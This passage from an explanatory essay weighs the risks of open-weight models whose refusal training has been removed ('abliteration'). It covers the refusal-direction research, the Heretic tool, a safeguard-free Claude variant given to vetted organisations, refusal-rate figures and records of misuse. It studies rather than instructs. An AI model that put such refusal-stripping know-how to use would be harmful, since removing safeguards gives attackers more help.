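Advocates of open models point out that people can run them on their own computers, adapt them and often pay less. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for them is preventing a concentration of power. The article contrasts Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who wants more American open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Both companies have money at stake, and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives it another interest in open models.

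Open weights also make safety research possible. Thinking Machines notes that researchers discovered how shallow refusal is because they could study models directly.

Models that refuse less also have legitimate uses. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. Anthropic accepts that some people need such a model for security work. Baptista and Chen report that the company gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. So the disagreement is largely about whether someone should vet the users. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about hosting models stripped of their refusals.

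### How much risk a stripped model adds

How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker would otherwise use. Tech Against Terrorism compared models with ordinary web searches and found substantial added help. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other open-weight models and found little added help. Both findings can be right, because existing open-weight models may already provide much more help than a search.

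The added risk also depends on how well the original model refuses, so removing refusal matters most where refusal training has worked best. If ordinary models already answer 42% of harmful requests presented as research, removing refusal can raise that share by a factor of at most 2.4. In the same pilot test, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, so answering all the explosives requests would be about a fivefold increase.

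More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert, who supports open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos, and he saw little public evidence of new harm from it. He expected cyberattacks to increase faster but not to change in kind. On 30 October, after a series of serious vulnerabilities and a large cryptocurrency theft, he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

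Two months without a visible disaster is evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but weaker evidence against slower harm. Victims may discover an intrusion long after it happens, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

Evidence of actual misuse also doesn't establish how much harm uncensored models add. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, linked to more than 70 deaths, but these figures cover AI tools in general. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites research showing that criminals increasingly use uncensored models to power malicious services. To estimate the added harm, researchers would also need to know what the criminals could have done without those models.
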